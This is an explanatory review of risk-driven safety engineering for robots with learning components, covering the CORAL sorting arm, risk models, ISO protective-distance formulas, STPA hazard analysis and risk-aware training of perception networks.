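# Risk-driven engineering of autonomous systems that keep learning

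## The engineering loop and the systems it serves

In risk-driven engineering, engineers build and maintain a machine using an explicit record of what could go wrong. They use the record to decide what to test and change, and correct it with data from the running machine. This approach has drawn interest for robots, vehicles and aircraft because these increasingly contain learning-enabled components, such as neural networks for vision, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these components keep changing after the machine enters service, so earlier test results may no longer apply to them.

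### A robot that learns beside a person

*Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a small example, a robot arm called CORAL at the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, an applied research institute in Bolzano. The arm sorts objects from a conveyor belt by colour into a red, a green and a blue box, next to a person who can do the same job. A camera above the belt photographs each object, and software reduces the picture to a colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour it holds. A classifier uses the histogram to compute a probability for each box. If the highest is at least 0.38, the arm places the object on its own. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to do it, a depth sensor tracks the person's arm to the chosen box, and the classifier adjusts itself to that single example. The classifier starts with no training. The system is appealing because it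 is flexible. The robot learns a new sorting task by imitation, and, as Fraunhofer Italia's *CORAL* points out, nobody has to program it.

The threshold of 0.38 is just above one third, and the highest of three probabilities that add up to one cannot be less than a third, so the robot asks for help only when it is close to guessing. Rimawi set the threshold there to keep the robot from stalling when several boxes look about equally likely. The threshold does not account for the consequences of the arm going to the wrong box.

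Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) describe in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* how online training may lead to an injury. Training may leave the classifier inaccurate, an inaccurate classifier may make the arm move unexpectedly, and the arm may then strike the person who shares its workspace. Suppose a worker has watched the robot put red objects in the left-hand box all morning, and now leans over the right-hand box to clear it. If the classifier misreads one red object, the arm moves to the right-hand box, even though the motors, gripper and control software all work as designed.

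Engineers call the injury in this story the harm. The hazard is the state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, in this case an arm moving towards a place where a person may have a hand. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harmful event, so a slow, padded arm and a fast, bare one can present the same hazard but very different risks. The operating domain is the set of conditions the system is designed for. For CORAL it would include a range of belt speeds, a set of colours and a range of light levels. Light matters a good deal because the classifier works from colour alone.

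### From machine safety to a loop

Machine builders assessed risk long before their machines could learn. *Safety of machinery* (2010), a general design standard from the International Organization for Standardization known as ISO 12100, sets out the basic procedure. The designer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm from each, and judges whether the risk is low enough. If it is not, the designer first changes the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally provides instructions and warnings for the user. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk.

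This suits a press or a saw, whose behaviour the designer can describe in full, but is harder to apply to a classifier that retrains itself. Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, note that an earlier example of a risk assessment for a collaborative robot, which followed ISO 12100, did not consider AI components. Standards committees have since begun to address AI, though cautiously. ISO issued a technical report on machine learning in machinery in January 2021, but it covers only learning that acts within specified limits, and excludes learning that goes beyond them with unpredictable effects, according to the scope reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021). ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition of ISO 12100, adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the clause on identifying hazards, and has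 a new subclause on remote software updates. A ballot on a third draft opened on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *Informazione tecnica HSE* (2026), an Italian technical bulletin.

The explicit proposal for a loop came from outside the committees. Camilli and colleagues, software and robotics researchers in Bolzano, Trento and Innsbruck, set it out in 2021 with the sorting robot as their running example, and Adigun and colleagues, largely the same group, then developed it in more detail. They kept the three stages of ordinary machine-safety assessment, which are identifying hazards, evaluating risks and reducing them. They added a risk model that covers what the learned component perceives, a way to derive tests from that model, and a feedback step that uses the test results to correct the risk model and guide the component's retraining. Both papers present a research programme with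 worked illustrations, and neither reports a factory that has run the whole loop.

### Once around

The loop begins with the risk model, an explicit record of goals, situations, harmful events, their likelihood and their effects. The group draws it as a diagram in the RiskML notation. One branch for the sorting robot covers close interaction. While a person and the arm share the space, the distance between them may become too small, which would defeat the goal of avoiding contact. The diagram links this situation to domain features, which are measurable characteristics of the surroundings that affect perception, such as the light level. Another branch treats learning itself as a risky situation. During online training, the classifier may be of poor quality, which defeats the goal of accurate learning.

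Engineers then choose a property that a simulator or sensor can measure, such as whether the distance between hand and arm has fallen below a limit, because they cannot measure "the robot is safe". In this example, the limit comes from a safety zone around the arm that grows as the arm speeds up, an approach the group takes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots.

Which evidence to use depends on the property. For the distance limit, the group chose many simulated runs, guided towards dangerous conditions by a search procedure. A mathematical proof might suit the software that brakes the arm, and factory-floor records would be the natural source for how often workers reach across the belt.

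Next the system runs, and each run shows whether the limit was kept or broken, along with the light level, speeds and positions that led to that result. In one set of runs that Adigun and colleagues use as an illustration, light below 100 lux, which they call a very dark environment, led to violations with very high likelihood. This result refines the risk model's estimate of how likely the harmful event is. However, because the search looks for violations, it finds them more often than they would occur in a working day. The runs are therefore better evidence of where the danger lies than of how often a worker will face it.

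The engineers could respond to the finding about light by installing lamps and forbidding operation in the dark, or by retraining the vision network on cases like the ones that failed. Both options reduce the risk, but they affect the last step, checking again, differently. The first leaves the network unchanged and narrows the operating domain, so earlier runs in good light still count. Retraining replaces the network that those runs tested, so the engineers have to repeat them, including the successful ones.

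An assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, keeps track of such dependencies. Adigun and colleagues derive it from the risk model. The claim that a goal is met rests on the claim that the risk from the harmful events is acceptable in a given situation, which in turn rests on test results. For the sorting robot, the top claim would be that no contact happens. It would rest on the claim that the distance rarely falls below the limit during close interaction. The evidence for that claim would be the simulated runs, listed with the network version and range of light levels they apply to. When someone replaces the network or dims the hall, an engineer can trace the argument upwards from the affected evidence to see which claims have lost their support.

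### Before deployment and after

All of these steps can take place before the first robot reaches a factory. The group's own demonstration covered only part of the loop. Adigun and colleagues ran the tests and worked out which conditions led to violations. They describe better lighting and retraining as options for engineers, but do not report changing the system or testing it again. Camilli and colleagues call their data "run-time evidence", which means data about behaviour gathered while the system runs, either in simulation or in the field. Theirs came from simulation. They proposed placing the robot's software in a simulated workcell, and Adigun and colleagues built a prototype on the robot simulator CoppeliaSim. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the robot's actions changed the camera's next images, as they do in use. The group had good reason to insist on this, because earlier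 experiments on self-driving software, which Adigun and colleagues cite, had found that tests on stored data uncovered fewer safety violations than closed-loop tests.

Feedback from the field is a further step. Adigun and colleagues allow for direct measurement in production, but observe that engineers usually turn to simulators for safety-critical robots. After deployment, engineers would follow much the same sequence. They would record the robot's behaviour in the factory, compare it with the risk model, correct the model, prepare a change, and test the change before installing it. They would keep modelling risks and choosing properties, as they did at the design stage, for as long as the robot is in use.

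A simulator has the exact positions of the hand and the arm at every instant, whatever the simulated camera detects, but on a factory floor a sensor has to supply them. If that sensor is the same camera, with the same learned component behind it, then any hand the component overlooks is also missing from the log, so the log omits the most dangerous moments. Field evidence about a learned component therefore needs a second source, such as an independent sensor or reports from the workers.

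### Updates and online learning

Learned components change after deployment through updates or online learning, and different evidence remains valid after each. In an update, engineers retrain the component and install the new version as a new release. Online learning changes the component while the system is operating, without a separate release, as in CORAL's classifier.

An update gives the engineers a fixed version to test. They can rerun the old tests on it, compare the results, and hold back the release if the new version does worse. Evidence about parts the update did not change, such as the arm's brakes, remains valid as long as the new version does not use those parts in new ways.

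Online learning offers no such pause. Rimawi recorded a two-hour session in which CORAL and its human partner carried out 266 actions, 19 of them by the person. The classifier learns from each human placement, so it changed 19 times, and a test run at the start of the session would have applied only to the classifier before its first change. Test results remain valid only if they hold whatever the classifier has learned. For example, if a separate device that does not learn stops the arm whenever a person comes too near, its test results still apply after all 19 changes. However, the device must be independent of any component that learns. In the emergency braking example that Adigun and colleagues use, a neural network detects the operator and feeds the controller that stops the arm, so changing the network also changes the safeguard.

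Engineers can also try to make an argument about the learning procedure itself, for instance that no single example can shift the classifier by more than a certain amount. This is harder, and the 2021 proposals do not include such an argument. Their risk model includes online training, but the simulated demonstration used a vision network that the engineers had trained beforehand to detect objects and the operator's hands, so it covered only the part of the loop that suits updates.

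### Why one assessment is not enough

A safety assessment made before release is based on assumptions about the surroundings, the use and the component. The surroundings can change in a second if a lamp fails. Use changes less noticeably. Adigun and colleagues mention that operators differ in their attitudes, and that people may come to rely more or less on the robot's decisions over time, which changes the learned component's inputs. With CORAL, the change can go further because an operator can teach it a new task by demonstration, without an engineer present.

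Rimawi's experiments show how a change in the surroundings can change a learning component. He first rated the robot's parts by how much their failure would affect, and found the availability of the lights highly critical because the classifier depends on the camera, which needs light. So he let the classifier settle and then switched off the lamp above the belt. Before the switch, the robot had carried out 79 per cent of the actions by itself. With the lamp off, this fell to 53 per cent, but it eventually recovered as the person's placements taught the classifier what the objects looked like in poor light. When he switched the lamp back on, performance dropped again. The robot carried out only 49 per cent of the actions by itself in this last phase, although it had first learned under the same lighting, because the classifier had adapted to poor light and partly lost what it had learned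 before.

This was a single run on the real robot, and it measured independence, not safety. A robot that never asked for help would have scored perfectly even if it put every object in the wrong box. Still, the second drop is hard to explain except by what the classifier had learned in between, and it was not an isolated result. When Rimawi put the system through repeated disturbances and repairs, it became progressively less steady. In the first disturbed period, it spent about three times as long above the acceptable level of independence as below it. By the third period, it spent more time below that level than above it.

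The manager of such a robot can choose whether its classifier learns from the disturbed images. *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice for a decision-support tool fitted to the same machine. If the classifier learns from the images, it copes better on its own while the fault lasts but is more likely to make mistakes once the fault is repaired. Keeping the images out of training protects what the classifier had already learned but leaves the robot dependent on outside support until the repair. This production choice also determines whether the classifier that runs after the repair is the one the engineers assessed.

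## Hazard analysis: from risks to properties that can be checked

Hazard analysis turns a risk, such as a robot arm moving towards a person's hand, into a property that engineers can check again after every change to a learned component. People still do most of this analysis by hand. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) finds that robot builders rely on experience, expert judgement and simple aids such as checklists. Huck thinks this works for fairly simple robot systems but scales badly to more complex ones.

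### The risk model, element by element

Camilli and colleagues drew a diagram for the sorting robot that sets out this thinking in a fixed notation. The notation, RiskML, comes from earlier work on the risks of choosing open-source software components.

An analyst starts with a goal, something a person wants to achieve or preserve. For safety, the goal is "contact does not happen". It supports a broader goal of successful collaboration, which in turn supports a general goal of trust. The analyst then records a situation in which the goal is in danger, here "close interaction". An indicator shows whether the situation holds. The indicator for close interaction is whether the person and the robot are both in the shared space.

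The group added domain features to RiskML. Close interaction includes features for the light level, the person's speed (0 to 2.0 metres per second) and the robot's speed (0.5 to 2.0). Adigun and colleagues add the camera's position, the background colour and its contrast with the operator. A network receives pixels, and an engineer cannot sensibly list the dangerous combinations of a million pixel values. Domain features let the engineer describe conditions with settings such as a lamp at 100 lux and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, which a simulator can turn into realistic pictures.

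An event is a change that affects a goal, in this case "insufficient distance". The situation exposes the system to the event with some likelihood, and the event has an impact on the goal. An impact can also be good, as when the arm stops in time. If the experts do not rate an impact, the model treats it as high. The event's condition, that the distance between person and robot is less than a threshold x, is the property to verify. The rest of the diagram shows why the distance matters and when to monitor it.

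The branch for online training is less complete. Camilli and colleagues explain how to measure distance, but not how to measure "poor AI quality", the event in this branch.

Experts can derive domain features from a hazard analysis instead of relying on intuition alone. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* for a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They start from the hazard that the car fails to detect an object properly, and trace its causes with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller events that produce it. For each event they list the conditions that affect it: rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun for detection, and a wet or snow-covered road for braking. They then give each condition a range and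 a unit, such as lux for light or metres of visibility for fog.

### How large the distance must be

The threshold x marks the edge of the safety zone around the arm, so it changes with the arm's speed. ISO/TS 15066 provides a formula for it as part of speed and separation monitoring, a way of working in which the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula for this protective separation distance:

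Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake, and Ss is the distance it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, so Sh is 1.6 × (Tr + Ts), where Tr is the reaction time and Ts is the stopping time. Sr is the robot's speed multiplied by Tr.

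The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts. It reports that the original formulas are now in a binding annex (Annex L of the standard's second part), whereas many in the industry had regarded the specification's methods as recommendations. The worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) still uses the same quantities.

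Suppose a person walks towards the sorting robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. The three margins total 0.2 metres. The last column shows what happens if the vision network takes 0.2 seconds longer to detect the person.

| Part of the distance | As designed | With 0.2 s more delay |
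|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, Sh | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, Sr | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Braking, Ss | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins, C + Zd + Zr | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance, Sp | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

The delay costs 0.52 metres, because person and arm keep closing at a combined 2.6 metres per second until the brakes come on.

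Engineers can also work backwards to find how much extra delay the system can tolerate. Suppose the camera in this workcell first sees a person clearly 1.3 metres from the arm. That leaves 0.21 metres to spare, enough for about 0.08 seconds of extra delay. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the neural network can miss the person in two consecutive pictures, which adds 0.07 seconds, but not in three. This turns the risk of injury into a requirement that engineers can test every new version of the network against.

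### Where the numbers come from

Learned detectors can be much slower than in this example. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured four of them on a real robot arm. They flashed a light and timed how long the system took to process the image and slow the arm to a safe speed. The longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds, for a network that estimates body posture, to 812 milliseconds, for one that labels each part of the body. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 metres in the shorter time and 1.30 metres in the longer. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a robot with a proximity sensor that reacts in 4 milliseconds. Even with the arm moving at 5 metres per second, this robot needs a distance of only 0.236 metres, excluding the sensor's own margins.

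The slowest network also located the body most accurately, and the robot finished its screwing task fastest with it, in 22.8 seconds on average against 27.0 with a laser scanner. Delay is therefore only one factor in choosing a detector. Bricher and Müller timed each network for only five minutes, so delays longer than their observed maximum of 812 milliseconds may occur in a year of operation. They tested one person on one task and present the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device.

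The other inputs need the same scrutiny. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 metres per second, half the usual value, because the workspace is small. It also uses a reaction time of 0.08 seconds for the controller, although its perception system updated only ten times a second. A hand can move for a tenth of a second between updates, which alone adds 0.11 metres at the speeds the paper assumes.

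Values that were right on the first day can also become wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* points out that heat, payload, worn parts and dirty sensors all affect braking or sensing. In its example, the required distance starts at 1.90 metres, so a robot 2.0 metres from a person is far enough away. Under the degraded conditions of a later day, the same robot is 0.86 metres too close. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time also depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can only measure many stops and use the worst. If the balancing software is learned, updating it changes the protective distance even when the camera and its network stay the same.

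Large margins are safe but slow the robot down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a form of the rule that gives the highest permitted speed for the current distance. With their settings, the arm may approach at about 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, and must almost stop at half a metre. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a robot under this rule averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that also predicted the person's movement from measured acceleration completed 994 laps, though it strayed a long way from its planned path. Factories therefore have a strong reason to replace fixed assumptions with measurements, but each replacement makes the safe distance depend on one more output of the perception system.

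### What to require of the system and of the network

The distance condition is a system-level property. To check it, engineers need the whole robot, or a simulation of it, with a person moving around. The limit on missed pictures is a component-level property, which they can check by running the network alone on recorded images.

Only the system-level property is directly about harm. In one simulation by Adigun and colleagues, the conveyor belt sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm sped up with it, so the protective zone around the arm grew, and the operator's left hand was very close to the arm while partly hidden from the camera. Testing the network on clear pictures of hands would not have revealed this hazard. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new ISO 10218 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole application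 and not on the robot alone.

Component-level properties are still useful because they are easy to recheck after retraining, and a failed check shows which component needs work. However, they hold only for the speeds and distances used to derive them. If a manager raises the arm's speed in the example from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second and the brakes slow it at the same rate, the protective distance becomes 1.57 metres. The workcell with 1.3 metres of clear view is then unsafe even if the network detects everyone.

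A good component-level property specifies how far away the person is and how long the network may miss them, which average accuracy does not. At 30 pictures a second, a camera takes 864,000 in an eight-hour shift, and a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time gets 864 of them wrong. If these errors are isolated missed detections, each delays the reaction by a thirtieth of a second, which the example workcell can tolerate. If all 864 come in a row while a worker in dark gloves clears the belt, the network misses that worker for almost half a minute. Accuracy is even less informative when people are rarely near the arm. If they appear in one picture in a hundred, a network that never reports anyone is right 99 per cent of the time.

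In practice, errors cluster around particular body parts and poses. Bricher and Müller found that posture estimation made comparatively large errors on arms, and that both networks that locate body parts had trouble with the outstretched arms of seated people far from the camera. In certain poses, the simplest detector found no body at all. People reach into a robot's workspace with their arms, so errors on arms matter more than the same number of errors on legs. This is also the reason for weighting a network's training by risk.

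Researchers often test another component-level property, robustness, by changing a picture slightly and checking whether the network's answer changes. Adigun and colleagues object that most methods for generating these changes ignore the system around the network and often produce unrealistic pictures. Robustness matters for preventing harm when the change can occur in practice, for instance through sensor noise, a dirty lens or deliberate tampering, and when the resulting error lasts long enough, close enough to the arm, to use up the margin. In the example, an error on a single picture lasts a thirtieth of a second. A perfectly robust network can still be dangerous if it overlooks a dark glove in every slightly altered version of the picture.

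### Looking for hazards in the control loops

RiskML lets experts record hazards but gives little help in finding them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding hazards. It treats safety as a matter of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps: define the accidents to prevent, draw the control loops, find the control actions that could be unsafe, work out what could cause them, and write safety requirements.

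For the sorting robot, the accident is an injury to the worker. In the main loop, the vision network and the controller send commands to the motors, and the camera returns information about what happened. The analyst then takes each command and asks four questions about it. With the command to stop, the answers might be as follows:

- Could it be dangerous not to give the command? Yes, if a hand is inside the protective distance.
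- Could it be dangerous to give it? Yes, if the arm stops while pressing a hand against the edge of a box.
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? It comes too late if the network misses three pictures.
- Could it last too long or end too soon? It ends too soon if the arm starts again while the hand is still there but hidden behind the gripper.

The questions are useful because a team concerned only with a robot that fails to stop could easily overlook the danger of stopping, as in the example of the trapped hand.

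Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to learning systems. One combines STPA with bow-tie diagrams, which place a hazard between its causes and its consequences. All but two of the papers analyse only the system in operation. This is a serious gap, because the cause of a network's mistake may lie in the data or the training. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation. They apply it to an emergency braking system for cars, which learned by trial and error from a reward. In the training loop, the developer is the controller, and one unsafe action is to write an incomplete reward, such as one that omits a secondary goal. This mistake can lead to wrong braking commands on the road, and an analysis of the car alone would not find it.

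The same method works for retraining the sorting robot's vision network. The engineer selects pictures, trains the network and releases the new version, with test results and factory records as feedback. The engineer could hold back an update that fixes a known blind spot, release a version that nobody has tested in dim light, release a version before its tests have finished, or stop collecting pictures before the night shift. Each possibility can be turned into a rule that a colleague can check, such as requiring a new set of distance tests at the lowest permitted light level before every release.

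Online learning changes the diagram. The classifier learns from the worker's placements, so the worker controls both the sorting and the training. Nobody evaluates the new classifier before the robot uses it. An analyst who draws this loop can see that the evaluation step is missing and ask what protects the worker instead.

DeepSTPA also analyses the network layer by layer, but this part is less convincing. For one fault in the braking network, the requirements are to vary the training data, balance exploration against known good actions, replay past experience and reshape the reward. These are ordinary training advice, and none of them sets a limit that a test could check.

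### How complete are these analyses?

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They rate DeepSTPA as finding hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as finding them "partially", but say DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. These are their own ratings, and they did not count the hazards each method found or have independent teams try both. A method that adds loops to the diagram will also naturally produce more entries.

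*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) offers firmer evidence about conventional software. After training, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, STPA or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and scores them. The researchers measured how many of the software safety requirements the students identified and how long they took. STPA was the most effective but the slowest. The sample was small and included only students, and the researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with safety experts in industry.

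*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) covers a learning system, though not a physical one. Its lead author carried out three FMEA and three STPA analyses of the development of a text-to-image model, each taking 10 to 12 hours. Three co-authors commented on the drafts. FMEA produced failures with priority scores, while STPA produced unsafe control actions and matching safety requirements, so counting the entries does not show which method found more. One person led all six analyses, so the study also cannot show how much the results depend on the analyst.

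To measure how complete a hazard analysis is, researchers need to know in advance which hazards exist. Huck deliberately built design flaws into simulated workcells and tested whether a computer search could find them. This measures how well the search finds those flaws, but not flaws that nobody thought to include. Comparable experiments in which several expert teams analyse the same learning robot are hard to find, so the case for using STPA on such machines relies mainly on the method's logic and on results from ordinary software.

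### Missing hazards, guessed likelihoods and vague goals

Engineers cannot derive a property or a test from a hazard they have not identified. Huck observes that analysts often overlook hazards that arise from interactions between parts. Similarly, Gleirscher (2019) notes in *Risk Structures* that risk models often label only some states as safe or dangerous. Engineers can treat the unlabelled states as safe until they find a danger, as Gleirscher does, or as dangerous until they have grounds to call them safe. He warns that treating them as dangerous can be too restrictive.

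Defenders of risk modelling reply that the model is a draft, which tests and operation will correct. Huck proposes computer search for the same purpose, to supplement expert analysis. These are good but partial answers. A simulation can reveal an unexpected combination of light and speed, but not the danger of a loose sleeve if the simulated worker has no sleeves. Adding detail helps, but Huck found that it also creates too many possible cases to search completely. The case for the cautious choice is therefore stronger for a component that keeps changing than for a press or a saw, at least where slowing down is an acceptable response to an unfamiliar state.

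Another complaint about likelihoods is that experts simply guess them. Camilli and colleagues answer that simulated runs will correct the first guesses. STPA largely avoids the issue because, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, it does not focus on how likely a failure is. The distance formula also needs no likelihood for a person walking towards the arm, since it assumes that someone does. But a team with a long list of hazards and two weeks to work on them still has to decide where to start, and that involves some estimate of likelihood.

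Data can replace some of the guesses, though experts still have to examine the result. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined the limits for their parking system with an algorithm that learns rules from simulation records. One of the published rules places speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour outside the operating domain. Another allows speeds above about 57 kilometres per hour under the same light, sun and fog conditions, provided the rain is not too heavy. These rules contradict each other, so an engineer who installed them without checking would leave the car with no clear speed limit.

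The hardest objection is that some properties cannot be specified. Adigun and colleagues acknowledge that defining acceptable behaviour for a learned component is not straightforward. For example, nobody can write down which pixels make up a hand. They propose specifying the component's effect in the world instead. This works well for contact, because a distance is easy to define however the network recognises people.

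Turning risks into checkable properties works less well higher up the diagram, where the goals are "trust built" and "human needs respected". Himmelsbach and colleagues note that protecting an operator can include preventing psychological harm from threatening movements. An arm could keep its protective distance and still frighten the person beside it. Engineers could count how often the worker steps back from the arm, but they would have to ask the worker whether fear was the reason.

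## Mathematical analysis: which perception errors matter most

For the sorting robot, a distance formula showed that the vision network can safely miss a person in two consecutive pictures but not in three. Few machines have such a formula, and the formula does not rank errors by how dangerous they are. Placing a hand 10 centimetres too far from the arm is more dangerous than placing it 10 centimetres too close, but an ordinary accuracy score counts both errors equally. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to calculate the danger of each possible error in each situation, and used the results to train safer networks.

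### From an error to its later cost

The running example is a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. A small neural network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two consecutive camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to choose how hard the motor pushes. The pendulum fails if it leans more than 45 degrees. Given the true angle and speed, the controller always keeps it upright, so only perception errors make it fall.

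Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the right. If the network estimates 0.4 radians, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the network estimates zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so mean squared error, the usual training loss, penalises them equally.

To measure the difference, Corso and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that moves from state to state in steps. At each step there is an action and a cost. The next state depends on the current state and the action, partly by chance, but on nothing earlier. Normally the action is what the machine does. Here, the action is the perception error, which an error model picks at random according to how likely each error is in the current state. One step then works as follows:

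true state s → error ε → perceived state s + ε → controller's command → next state

The cost for the pendulum is its angle from upright at the end of a 20-step episode. The calculation starts at the last step, where the cost is known, and works backwards, combining the costs of all the states that each error could lead to. Because the network may make further errors, each error has a range of possible later costs, each with its own probability. For the pendulum, the calculation took less than a minute on one processor.

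### Conditional value at risk

The average of these later costs can hide a rare disaster. Corso and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst 1 − α share of the costs, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.8, for example, it averages the worst fifth. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible cost.

Suppose each of two errors can lead to ten equally likely futures. After error A, the pendulum's final angles in degrees are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 12 and 38. After error B, they are 8 in five futures and 9 in the other five.

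| α | Futures that count | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | Worst five | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | Worst two | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | Worst one | 38.0 | 9.0 |

At α = 0.8, error A is almost three times as risky as error B because it brings the pendulum close to falling in one out of ten futures, even though it looks milder on average.

The risk function gives this value for every combination of state and error:

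ρ(s, ε) = conditional value at risk of the later cost, after error ε in state s

Corso and colleagues chose this cautious measure because engineers may need the risk function before they have trained the network, when the error model is partly a guess. Giving more weight to bad outcomes offers some protection if the real network makes dangerous errors more often than the error model predicts.

### Two ways to use it in training

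The first use is to add the risk to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ε)

The ordinary loss pushes all errors towards zero. The added term pushes the remaining errors in the less dangerous direction, and λ sets how strongly. For the leaning pendulum, the added term makes the network less likely to underestimate the lean. If every error in a state carries the same risk, the term has no effect there, however high that risk is.

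An aircraft detector either reports another aircraft or does not, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Corso and colleagues therefore use the network's confidence p that an aircraft is present. They set the risk to p times the risk after a detection plus (1 − p) times the risk after a miss. Training then raises the confidence most where a miss would do the most harm.

The second use is to choose training data. Each state gets a weight:

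w(s) = risk of the worst error in s − risk of zero error in s

Engineers collect more examples from states with high weights. A state in which collision is certain gets a low weight, because good perception cannot change the outcome. In the aircraft study, the aircraft climbs at 8 metres per second, so it needs more than six seconds to gain 50 metres. If another aircraft is at the same height and two seconds away, the two will pass dangerously close whether or not the camera detects it. Both risks in the subtraction are high, and their difference is close to zero. The highest weights go to states with just enough time to escape if the network detects the other aircraft now.

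The weight also depends on how engineers define the cost function. Braking half a second before an unavoidable crash still reduces the impact speed. The state before such a crash gets no weight if the cost function records only whether a crash happens, but it gets some weight if the function records impact speed, and the network then sees more examples of it.

### What the experiments found

To test the new loss on the pendulum, Corso and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 examples with noisy images. They measured the mean time to failure over 100 runs of at most 500 steps each, and repeated the experiment five times. The mean rose from 234 steps with the ordinary loss to 492 with the risk-aware loss. To test choosing training data by risk, they trained networks on only 50 examples. Networks trained on evenly spread examples lasted 152 steps on average, while those trained on risk-chosen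 examples reached the maximum of 500 in all five trials.

These are the best results from five settings of α. With the other four settings, risk-chosen data gave means between 273 and 438 steps, still better than 152, but results varied a lot between trials. Both techniques did worst at the highest α. Corso and colleagues suggest that the calculation had become too pessimistic. With the worst possible error at every later step, the pendulum falls whatever the network reports now, so accurate perception seems to make no difference in any state.

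The aircraft experiment was more realistic, using a detector to find other aircraft in camera images and a controller to command a climb or descent. The group trained the detector on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator and tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters. Without avoiding action, every encounter would end in a near-collision, with the aircraft within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other. Risk-chosen data reduced near-collisions by 33 per cent compared with ordinary training, and adding the new loss increased the reduction to 37 per cent. The new loss alone helped only slightly, possibly because missing an aircraft has no harmless opposite error that the detector could make instead, as the pendulum network can.

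With both techniques, 79 per cent of the network's detections were correct, compared with 78 per cent before, and it found 39 per cent of the aircraft in a set of test pictures, compared with 38. The network was about as accurate as before, so it avoided more collisions by making fewer of the errors that lead to them, rather than by reporting aircraft everywhere. This is good evidence for the central idea, but weaker evidence about real flight, because the aircraft flew in straight lines and almost head-on, and even the improved network missed most aircraft in the test pictures.

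### The assumptions behind the numbers

The method changes only the perception, not the controller. It also relies on the error model, which for the aircraft covers only missed detections. False alarms count as harmless because they do not raise the risk of collision in this model, although they cause unnecessary manoeuvres.

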